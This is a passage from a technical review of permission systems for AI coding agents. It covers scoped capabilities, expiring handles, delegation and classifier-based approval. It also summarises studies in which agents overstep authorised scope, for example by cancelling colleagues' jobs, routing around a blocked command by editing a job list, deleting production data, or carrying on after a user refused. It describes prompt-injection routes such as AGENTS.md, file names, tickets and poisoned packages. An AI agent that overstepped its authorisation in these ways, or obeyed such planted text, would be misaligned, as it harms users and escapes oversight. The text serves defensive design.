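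### What happened in 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed a hostile instruction in the project's README, its AGENTS.md (a file of instructions that coding agents load automatically), a skill file, a source code comment or the test output. The instruction asked for something that looked like ordinary maintenance, such as running one of the project's own utilities. They ran each combination three times under four conditions, all with the same division into four agents.

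| Condition | Attack took effect | Repair completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for every agent | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of prohibitions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

Dividing the work between agents gave little protection when every agent had full access. The fixed list hardly helped, because the attacks used nothing on it. With CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness usually blocked it, so a more careful model doesn't explain the result.

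All three attacks that succeeded under CapScope came through AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues identify two ways for an attack to succeed. A sub-agent may receive more access than its step needs, such as write access to a whole folder instead of one file. Hostile text can also influence how the orchestrator describes a step, so that the sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wants. In both cases the permission is within the ceiling, so INVOKE does not refuse it.

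An attacker who knew about CapScope would target the orchestrator, so the 3 successes in 15 runs through AGENTS.md may be a better guide to the risk than the overall 3 in 75. Designers could reduce this risk by keeping untrusted text away from the agent that grants permissions, as the split between reader and actor does.

The experiment was small and used one inexpensive model, qwen3.5-flash. The researchers caution that large refactoring jobs might suffer more from missing permissions. Still, the difference between 33 and 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

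CapScope's guarantee depends on every tool call passing through the check and on the first model receiving no hostile input. That model reads only file names, but an outside contributor can put hostile text in a file name, and the experiment didn't test this.

CapScope doesn't protect confidentiality. It checks each call separately and doesn't track where data goes, so an agent allowed to read a private file and write a public one can copy the contents across. Its read limits also apply only to the file-reading tool. Any agent with the command tool can run search programs such as `grep`, which can open files outside the agent's permitted folders. In the example, the runner can read only `tests/` with the file tool but could search the rest of the project from the command line. A sandbox has to close this gap and contain any hostile code that `pytest` runs.

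### Withdrawing permissions with PORTICO

CapScope's permissions last for the life of the agent that holds them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses permissions that outlast their purpose. For each task, its system, PORTICO, uses a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never have, and which events end a temporary permission.

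His main example is a change to a timeout setting that begins in one file, `src/api.py`, and has to continue in another, `src/serialization.py`.

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its tests and the test command.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests access to the second file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for a stated file and action until the permission ends.
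4. It reads and edits the second file through the handles.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the options it shows the model.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

The event that ends a permission has to come from a source the model can't fake, such as a test run that PORTICO itself started or a person's decision. PORTICO ignores the model's own claims that it has finished a step. The agent could keep a permission longer by leaving the tests broken, but in this contract the permission also ends when the agent moves to the next phase of the task.

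A handle stops working when the task it was issued for ends. A one-hour token, by contrast, might expire halfway through a long repair or remain valid for 50 minutes after a short one.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed all ten. In six other cases, a live model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old permission to change a file, alter Git's data or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the comparison system carried them out.

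These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws permissions will honour old ones. They confirm that PORTICO's mechanism works but don't measure how often a real agent would misuse a leftover permission. The samples are also smaller than the number of runs, because Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of one task as checks on reproducibility, not as independent evidence. In a test on 14 tasks from real Python projects, agents took no forbidden actions under any condition, even with full access.

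PORTICO also relies on every call passing through it, on a correct classification of what each call does, and on a good contract. If the contract grants access to the wrong file, PORTICO allows that access. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write.

If an agent has read a private file, the contents stay in its context after PORTICO cancels the handle. If the data is secret, the harness therefore has to deny the agent any channel for sending data out from then on, or end the agent and start a new one with a clean context.

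### Keeping track of delegated permissions

Permissions are harder to withdraw when agents pass them to each other. Suppose the company lets the orchestrator push code, and the orchestrator passes this permission to the patcher. If the company then withdraws the orchestrator's permission, the patcher should lose it too. But if the company had also given the patcher permission directly, the patcher should keep it. A harness that records only which agents can currently push can't distinguish these cases.

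*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system must retain such differences in the history of grants to make correct decisions later. The paper also tests whether language models can decide correctly, using 16 pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite right answers. Four models that had only a short extract of past events got both answers right in at most 2 pairs. When a trusted program also supplied the decision, they got both right in 15 or 16 pairs. The harness should therefore keep the record of grants instead of relying on an agent's notes.

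*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a simpler rule for the harness to enforce. A sub-agent's permissions must be a strict subset of its parent's and can't last longer, and withdrawing the parent's credential cancels the permissions of every agent below it.

Current products differ in how they set permissions for sub-agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that the open-source agent OpenCode gives each kind of sub-agent its own tool permissions, which the harness enforces. In Claude Code, a sub-agent can have its own permission mode, which determines which actions need approval. But according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the parent's mode overrides the sub-agent's if the parent runs in auto mode or either of two other permissive modes, and interactive sessions start in auto mode by default. A designer who gives a sub-agent a stricter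 mode should check that it applies.

### Delay, lost context and wrong predictions

Runs with CapScope took, on average, more than twice as long as runs with full access. Bouras and colleagues couldn't separate the causes, but repeated refusals probably account for some of the delay. In 27 of the 34 runs where the model proposed the attacker's action, it did so more than once. Bouras and colleagues suggest that a person watching the run could end these repeated attempts at the first refusal, though they didn't test this. A harness could also automatically stop an agent that repeats a refused call. In Hu and colleagues' test, splitting the reader from the actor roughly doubled the cost of each task, because two models follow the same work.

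Dividing access can also leave information with an agent that can't act on it. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the runner worked out the correct edit but had no permission to make it, and the edit never reached the patcher. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the reader see everything the actor has done, which is safe because the reader has no power to act.

The harness may also predict the agent's needs wrongly. Two other CapScope repairs failed because the first model left out permission to edit the file with the bug, and the last three had passing tests but ran out of time. PORTICO completed 161 of 185 ordinary coding runs, compared with 180 with a fixed list of permissions. Without the ability to request more access, it completed only 21%. In a separate set of runs on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed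 all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and some models didn't request it again.

Both systems address this objection by letting a trusted source add permissions. CapScope can ask the user to approve one extra capability, which counts as a new use of MINT, but this option was off in the experiment. PORTICO can reopen a permission after a trusted event, such as a new step in the workflow. Santos-Grueiro argues that an incomplete task is at least visible, unlike a leftover permission.

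Ticket 412 would be a hard case for CapScope's prediction, because the developer typed only "fix ticket 412". The first model would have to guess which files the fix needs or permit edits to the whole repository. The developer could solve this by adding a line such as "the monthly sales report leaves out the last day". Or a reader could supply the file number, provided the harness accepts only files that the company allows for bug fixes.

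### Trusting a sub-agent's report

A sub-agent that lacks a permission may still get an agent that has it to act, by sending it a message. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a confused deputy attack between agents. In the login example, the runner can't replace the signing key, but it can report that the key needs replacing. If the orchestrator accepts the report and passes the job to the patcher, every check on the patcher's own permissions succeeds.

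Orchestrators often follow a sub-agent's risky advice even when another sub-agent contradicts it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators on 1,890 tasks in which one of four sub-agents had a risky goal and the other three served the user. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness. When the orchestrator had to consult all four, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

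The 72.0% covers only cases where a contradiction reached the orchestrator, and it does not measure actual harm. It was often highest in systems that caused little harm overall. Kimi-K3, for example, followed the risky advice in 92.0% of these cases but had the lowest harm score of all 16. Another limitation is that a language model judged the runs, although its judgements agreed fairly well with experts' on a sample.

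The orchestrator saw a label for each sub-agent that presented it as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family or to a different one. Swapping these labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. Of the three defences Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Requiring the orchestrator to verify a response before acting helped only when the harness passed on enough evidence.

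Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, checks the whole route of a request, not only the agent that makes the final call. It labels agents, tools and data sources, records how information flows between them, and applies rules to those paths. A rule could block any edit to the signing key that began with a report from the runner, or refer the edit to the user, while still letting the patcher edit the file for other reasons. SEAgent blocked every attack in Ji and colleagues' evaluation, but someone has to write rules that distinguish this path from the runner's useful reports about failing tests.

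The harness can check some of the sub-agents' claims itself. When the runner reports that the sales report tests pass, the harness can rerun them and read the result from the test program. It can also get the list of changed files from Git instead of from the patcher's description. The orchestrator then has to rely on a sub-agent's word only for judgements, such as the likely cause of the bug.

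## Who approves an exception

Suppose the agent working on ticket 412 traces the error to `src/shared/dates.py`, a module that several reports use. The agent's permissions cover only `src/reports/`, so the harness refuses the edit. The developer who set the task could decide whether to widen the permission, or the decision could be left to a classifier (here, a second model that judges each action) or to a rule that an administrator wrote in advance for such cases.

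### How developers answer permission prompts

Claude Code originally left these decisions to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern routine commands that a careful user would also approve, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of the difference may be taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan.

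In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), which are common ways for data to leave.

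Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of those who reviewed most or all of the code carefully, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

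These are self-reported habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance can be sensible. But Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and about a third of those who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about requests over time. This is approval fatigue, where people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

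A sandbox reduces the number of prompts because the harness doesn't have to request approval for commands that can do little harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% drop in Claude Code's permission prompts. At that rate, a session would have eight prompts instead of 50.

### Saved approvals as permissions

Users can also avoid permission prompts by saving rules that approve commands in advance. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts Python and is therefore nearly as broad. 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode with no permission prompts.

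Apiiro found that saved rules can contain passwords, but even a rule without a password is a risk because it is a standing permission. If a developer approves Python to run one test, the rule still applies months later when an agent is reading a stranger's ticket. Auto mode ignores rules it detects as broad enough to run arbitrary code, but those rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

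A harness should not widen permissions because a user has approved many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. One of their interviewees stopped caring about the requests once they all looked alike.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

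Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Sandboxing could keep the refusal rate closer to 17% by reducing the number of prompts, but that rate is still poor.

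The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder. The decline during sessions is probably more reliable than the overall 13.6%, because all the testers worked in the same artificial setting.

The dangerous command was also obvious, which makes it easier to catch for a classifier that follows written rules. Anthropic didn't report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

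Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in a post that announced auto mode as the default and promoted longer autonomous runs and higher output. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the post's prompt injection results, and the human study needs it too.

The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

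### What auto mode sees and decides

In auto mode, Claude Code allows some tool calls without running the classifier. These include calls to tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and calls that a narrow saved rule permits. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can review them later in version control. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and attempts to start a sub-agent.

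The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile text usually arrives there. As a result, the classifier lacks facts it may need. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up.

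The decision has up to two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no, and errs towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs.
2. If it does, the model reasons about the same material before deciding. It compares the call with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for.

The rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending internal data outside, weakening security and bypassing review. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them.

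If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user for a decision, or stops if it is running unattended. Relying on the user at that point is questionable, because the session is one of the most suspicious the classifier has handled and the user may have stopped reading prompts.

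Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. The mode had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

The last figure represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't give permission to overwrite a branch's history.

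Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including whether a repository is public. After this work, the classifier's miss rate on attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

### Why an independent test found 81% misses

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for an agent to delete old branches or stored files, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, or restart services. Each test environment contained permitted targets and similar ones that the agent had to leave alone, such as a colleague's job. The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of which affected something off limits. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

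Ji and colleagues emphasise that the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's sample came from ordinary work in which Claude had occasionally gone too far, while this test focused on the boundary between permitted and forbidden targets.

The classifier never saw 93 of the 253 changes, which were file edits inside the project, but the 81% counts them as misses. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files in the project, so when an agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the list instead. In one traced example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel someone else's job but didn't check an edit that removed the same job from the list. The classifier missed 70% of the changes it did see.

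A more basic problem is that the requests often left out the rule that made an action wrong. In November 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* reran the 128 tasks on newer products. The checkers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Nearly all of these actions broke unstated rules. For instance, one request was to delete old files for a range of tickets, but it didn't say that only the user's own files were meant.

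The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, owner and component, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. Switching to a stronger model without stating the rules didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Much of the 81% therefore probably reflects missing information, and a human approver who didn't know the rules would have had the same difficulty.

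| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Actions it should have blocked | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on separate real calls |
| Anthropic, synthetic leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4%, on separate real calls |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, changes the classifier checked | 91 | 70% | 32% |
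| November rerun, original requests | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| November rerun, same actions with the rules stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |

The classifier's results also varied. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions three times without the added rules, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent that repeats a blocked request may therefore eventually get it through, so the harness should record refusals instead of running the classifier again on the same request.

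Stating the rules doesn't guarantee a checker will enforce them. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the rules stated, it approved 16 of the 30 out-of-scope actions it had rated as poorly authorised but medium risk. A checker shouldn't approve an action that lacks permission because it rates the risk as low.

### Rules set in advance

An administrator's rule applies the same way to the first request of the day and the five-hundredth, and hostile text can't change it. But someone has to foresee the case and write the rule in terms the harness can check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules in the instruction files that developers write for Claude Code. It notes that permission patterns can match commands, file paths and domains. They can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file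 contains.

Permission rules also have to specify who approves an exception. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) divided 113 people without software backgrounds into three groups. One group had to approve each action by a simulated agent, another relied on automated review, and the third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. All three groups supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request.

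People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. This was because 114 of their 140 rules were set to "ask", so most decisions came back to them later, and they usually approved. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133.

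These were everyday tasks, such as email and purchases, and the participants wrote rules for themselves. An administrator with security training might write better rules, but setting a rule to "ask" would still send the decision back to a busy developer. Administrators should therefore set rules to "allow" or "never" wherever the answer is clear.

In Claude Code's auto mode, administrators can add "hard deny" rules, which the classifier must apply even if a user requests the action. The user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so the sandbox, the token's permissions or the service itself also has to block any action that must never happen.

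### Matching the exception to the decider

The best decider depends on who has the necessary information and what a wrong answer would cost. For a bug-fixing agent, the division might look like this:

| Exception | Decider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a package from the company's approved list | Administrator's rule: allow | Common and easy to foresee |
| Publishing private code, or changing the agent's own permissions | Administrator's rule: never | No bug fix needs it, and a user or classifier might be deceived |
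| Running an unfamiliar program in a sandbox without secrets or network access | Classifier | Too frequent to ask about, with little harm from a mistake |
| Editing a shared module, or reading a related ticket | The developer | Depends on what the task was meant to include |
| Deploying software or deleting production data | The person responsible for that system | Hard to undo, and the developer may not know the consequences |

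The harness should apply the administrator's rules first, so that neither a classifier nor a developer can approve an action the company has prohibited. The classifier can then screen the remaining actions before the harness asks a person for approval. This keeps prompts rare, which makes developers more likely to read them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

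### A request that someone can judge

Even an attentive developer can't judge a prompt such as "Allow `python fix.py`?", which doesn't reveal what the program will do. For the shared date module, the harness could present this instead:

```
Action:       edit
Resource:     src/shared/dates.py
Destination:  branch ticket-412 (private, readable by the reports team)
Expires:      when the tests pass, or after 30 minutes
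Effect:       2 lines changed; 6 other reports use this file
Undo:         discard the branch
```

The request names one file because permission for all of `src/shared/` would include modules unrelated to dates. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague requests, and its results support stating the target exactly. Agents crossed at least one boundary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs, and they acted much less well when the target was unclear. Cues about how much damage an action could do barely made them more cautious, so a request that includes a warning still needs to name the file.

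The request also names one action, so approving the edit doesn't approve merging it. The expiry time prevents a decision about ticket 412 from becoming another standing permission. The destination shows who will be able to see the result, which the command alone may not reveal.

The harness should fill in these fields from Git, the code host and its own records. If the model writes them, a hostile ticket could influence the description that the developer relies on. Such facts mattered in the November experiment. Even with the rules stated, checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they saw only the job's number, and 4% when they could also read the earlier tool output, which showed who owned the job.

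The effect is harder to fill in when the agent wants to run a program. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary build files in one project and the entire source code in another, because each project has its own definition of the command. The paper's system, Caper, snapshots the sandbox, runs the command there and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to make. A model then approves or refuses those effects, and Caper restores the snapshot after a refusal.

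In tests where an ordinary command started a program with hidden harmful behaviour, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper also blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless program. Caper can't preview a push or a public comment by running it and then restoring a snapshot, because restoring doesn't retract what has left the sandbox. For those actions, the approval request should show the exact content and who will be able to read it.

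Caper's approver was a model, so whether previews also help people has not been tested. The survey of 203 developers gives some reason to think they do, because those who inspected diffs, which list the changed lines in a file, less often approved destructive commands or requests to read secrets without reviewing them closely.

A refusal needs a clear scope too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking but carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether this respected the refusal. Looking for another way is useful only if the developer objected to the method and not the result. The prompt should therefore let the developer answer either "not this way" or "do not change this file". If they choose the second, the harness should block changes to `dates.py` from every tool, including the shell.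 If nobody answers before the request expires, the harness should refuse it, and the agent can report that the fix needs a change to the shared module.

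## A permission set worked through for one agent

Suppose ticket 412 belongs to a company that sells reporting software to shops. The company has 40 private repositories, and eight developers can read the one with the report code. Customers can write in its tracker, and all staff can read every ticket. The developer who types "fix ticket 412" has 12 secrets on the same machine, including tokens, keys and database passwords.

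### The developer's access

An agent that runs under the developer's account can read 52 private items, counting each repository and each secret as one. It can send data out through three channels: the open web, comments on public repositories, and ticket comments that customers can see. Each channel reaches people who aren't entitled to see any of the items, so there are 52 × 3 = 156 combinations of item and channel that could leak data.

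The count helps a designer decide what to remove first. Hiding all 12 secrets removes 36 pairs, while closing the open web removes 52. But counting a secret as three pairs can understate its importance, because the secret may give access to more data or another channel. A database password gives access to customers' records, for example, and a publishing token lets the agent send files out as a package.

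The figure of 156 is also too low, because it leaves out other customers' tickets and the developer's personal files. It rests on the assumption that the company that runs the language model is entitled to everything the agent reads, which the two companies would have to settle in a contract.

### The narrow version

The table sets out permissions for the same job. Every grant ends when the agent's comment appears on the ticket, or after two hours.

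| Need | Grant | Enforcing component | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what is wrong | Read ticket 412 only | Ticket tool, with the number set by the harness | Hostile or misleading text in the ticket |
| Find and correct the fault | Read a copy of one repository, without its history; submit changes to the report code and its tests | Sandbox for reading; staged-write job for the changed files | A bad edit within those folders |
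| Run the tests | Run any program, with invented sales figures and no secrets | Sandbox | Test code that alters other files in the copy |
| Install the missing package | Download from a read-only mirror of approved packages | Egress allowlist | A harmful package that the company has approved |
| Fetch and push code | One fetch, and one push to the ticket's branch, with no visible secrets | Credential broker | Misuse of the permitted push |
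| Send the fix for review | One draft pull request, visible only to the repository's readers | Staged-write job and branch protection | A reviewer who misses a harmful change |
| Report the result | One internal comment on ticket 412 | Staged-write job | Code quoted to staff who can't read the repository |

The agent gets no web access, because the date library's package includes its documentation. Its copy of the repository has no commit history, so the agent can't find passwords that developers committed and later deleted. It also can't look up when the fault first appeared, which would make some bugs harder to fix.

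The agent can now read one private item, the report repository, and send data to three places: the package mirror, the pull request and the internal comment. The mirror accepts no uploads and doesn't pass package names on to the public registry. Everyone who can see the pull request can already read the repository. The remaining risk is that the agent could copy code into the internal comment, which nearly the whole staff can see, though only eight of them are entitled to the code.

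### Closing the last pair

The company could give all staff access to the repository, but that would widen many people's permissions to suit one agent. It could also have a program compare each comment with the repository and reject matching lines. This would catch quoted code but not a prose description of how the company calculates its figures.

A fixed comment works better. The agent chooses one of four outcomes (fix proposed, fault not reproduced, more information needed, or wider permission needed), and the harness writes the comment and adds the pull request's number. The agent's choice can carry at most two bits of information. Its explanation goes in the pull request, where only the eight developers can read it. If the tracker shows previews of linked pull requests, the company has to switch them off for this repository, or the explanation will appear on the ticket.

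With the fixed comment, support staff have to ask a developer what caused the fault before they can explain it to the customer. A company might reasonably decide that showing colleagues a few lines of code is a smaller problem. But someone could later make an internal comment public or paste it into an email, so the example company uses the fixed comment.

### What the agent could change or destroy

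The leak count doesn't cover damage. Five of the developer's 12 secrets permit changes to other systems: the production database, the staging database, the cloud account, the package registry and the deployment service. Counting the tracker and the developer's machine as one resource each gives these totals:

| Resource | Developer's access | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 40 | 1 branch |
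| Tracker | 1, with every ticket the developer can edit | 1 comment |
| Systems that the secrets open | 5 | 0 |
| Files | 1 machine | 1 disposable copy |
| Total | 47 | 3 |

The company can undo all three changes in the narrow version by discarding the copy, deleting the branch and correcting the comment. The branch is the most dangerous, because a reviewer may merge it, and the company would then run the agent's code for every customer.

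### A malicious ticket

Suppose the customer who wrote ticket 412 included instructions to reveal private data, and the model follows them. With the developer's access, the agent can read any of the 52 items and post it in a comment that the customer sees. With the narrow permission set, it has no access to secrets or other repositories and cannot write to the customer.

The agent can still change the report code. The company's software sends each shop its own sales figures, so a change that weakened the separation between shops could cause the next release to send the attacker other shops' figures. Neither count includes this route because it requires a person to merge the change, but a reviewer might miss the flaw. The company should have a test that produces a report for one invented shop and fails if another shop's figures appear. It should keep that test outside the folders where the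 agent may submit changes.

### A mistaken deletion

Even without an attacker misleading it, an agent may decide that old data is making the tests fail and delete it. With the developer's access, it works in the developer's own folder, which may contain changes that exist nowhere else. If it finds the production database's password, it can delete the company's live data, as the PocketOS agent did.

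In the narrow version, the agent can delete its copy of the repository, but the harness makes another. If the agent deletes report files and submits the result, the reviewer sees the deletions in the list of changes. The company loses the time the agent spent.

### A poisoned package

If the missing package contains hostile code, that code can run as soon as the agent installs the package. It runs without involving the model, so the model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't help. With the developer's access, the code can read all 12 secrets and send them anywhere.

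The mirror would block the package unless somebody had approved it. If it had been approved, the hostile code would run in a sandbox with one repository, no secrets and no route out. The code could still alter the files the agent is about to submit, so the staged-write job should work out the list of changed files itself instead of accepting one from the sandbox.

The sandbox protects only this job, though. The project already lists the package as a requirement, so other developers' machines and the release build will install it too until the company removes it from the mirror. The agent should need separate approval to add a new package to the project, because merging that change would spread the package to machines with far more access than the sandbox has.

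### When the fix needs a database migration

Now suppose the report code is correct but the stored data is wrong. Because of a time-zone error, the sales database records some sales from the last day of the month under the following month. The fix needs a migration, a script that changes a database's structure or contents, but the narrow set contains no permission for any database.

In Zorz's interview, Vinay Thakker would separate an agent's permission to propose an infrastructure change from any permission to apply one. The agent may draft the change and preview its effects, but the change then has to pass the review and release process that engineers' own changes go through. The same division works for ticket 412:

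| Step | Wider grant | Duration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the migration | Submit changes to the migrations folder | Until the draft pull request opens | The developer who set the task |
| Try it out | Use a temporary database of invented sales inside the sandbox | Until the job ends | Administrator's standing rule |
| Find out how much real data it affects | Call one tool that returns a number of rows | 30 minutes | The database's owner |
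| Apply it to production | None for the agent, because the release pipeline runs the merged script | One run | A reviewer and the database's owner |

A tool that returns only the sales table's row count lets the owner check whether the migration is about the expected size without letting the agent read customers' sales. If the developer expects a few thousand rows and the tool returns three million, the script is probably wrong. Giving the agent read access to the table would be simpler, but customers' sales would then be a second private item. The eight developers aren't entitled to those figures, so the pull request would become an outward channel for them. Sales could leak that way even with the fixed comment. With a free-text comment, there would be three possible leaks: code in the comment, sales in the comment and sales in the pull request.

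The owner also needs a way to undo the migration. The pipeline should make a backup first and store it where the migration's own credentials can't delete it. The script can write the corrected dates to a new column and leave the old one unchanged until the next monthly reports have come out right.

### Testing the permissions

The company should check that its software enforces the table. The most direct test is a script that runs without the model and makes one forbidden call for each limit, such as opening ticket 413, reading a file outside the repository, contacting an outside address, pushing to the main branch or posting a second comment. Every call should fail. Fixed rules decide these cases, so any call that succeeds reveals a fault, and the company can repeat the test whenever someone changes a setting.

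Tests with the real agent show how often the limits have to stop it. The company can take old tickets, add a harmless test instruction, such as a request to create an empty file in a forbidden folder, and record both whether the model tried and whether the attempt failed. If the model never tried, the run provides no evidence about the limits. Unlike the script, the model may also behave differently because it is in a test. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns about this.

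These tests belong on copies of the tracker and the code host. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from three American agencies, recommends having both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but using AI systems only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies must now use for AI.)

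#### Marker secrets

A marker secret is a fake credential that gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when someone uses it. The company can put one among the developer's real keys, outside the sandbox. If it appears in the agent's transcript, the file limits have failed, and if someone tries to log in with it, it has left the machine.

The company tests the outward channels with a second kind of marker, a unique, meaningless phrase added to a file in the report repository. It then searches for the phrase in ticket comments, network logs and public websites. This finds direct copies but not paraphrases or encoded copies, so a search with no matches is weaker evidence than a refused call in the scripted test.

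NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent's attempt to read the marker among the developer's keys would be a good example, even if the sandbox refuses it, because the agent's next attempt may reach a file nobody thought to protect.

#### Granted and used permissions

The harness's log shows which permissions the agent used. If the agent never read a linked ticket in 50 bug fixes, for example, the company can consider withdrawing that permission. The log wouldn't prove that the permission is unnecessary, because if 5.8% of jobs needed it, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of finding no use of it in 50. Removing it is still fairly safe, because the agent will report a refusal and a person can restore the permission.

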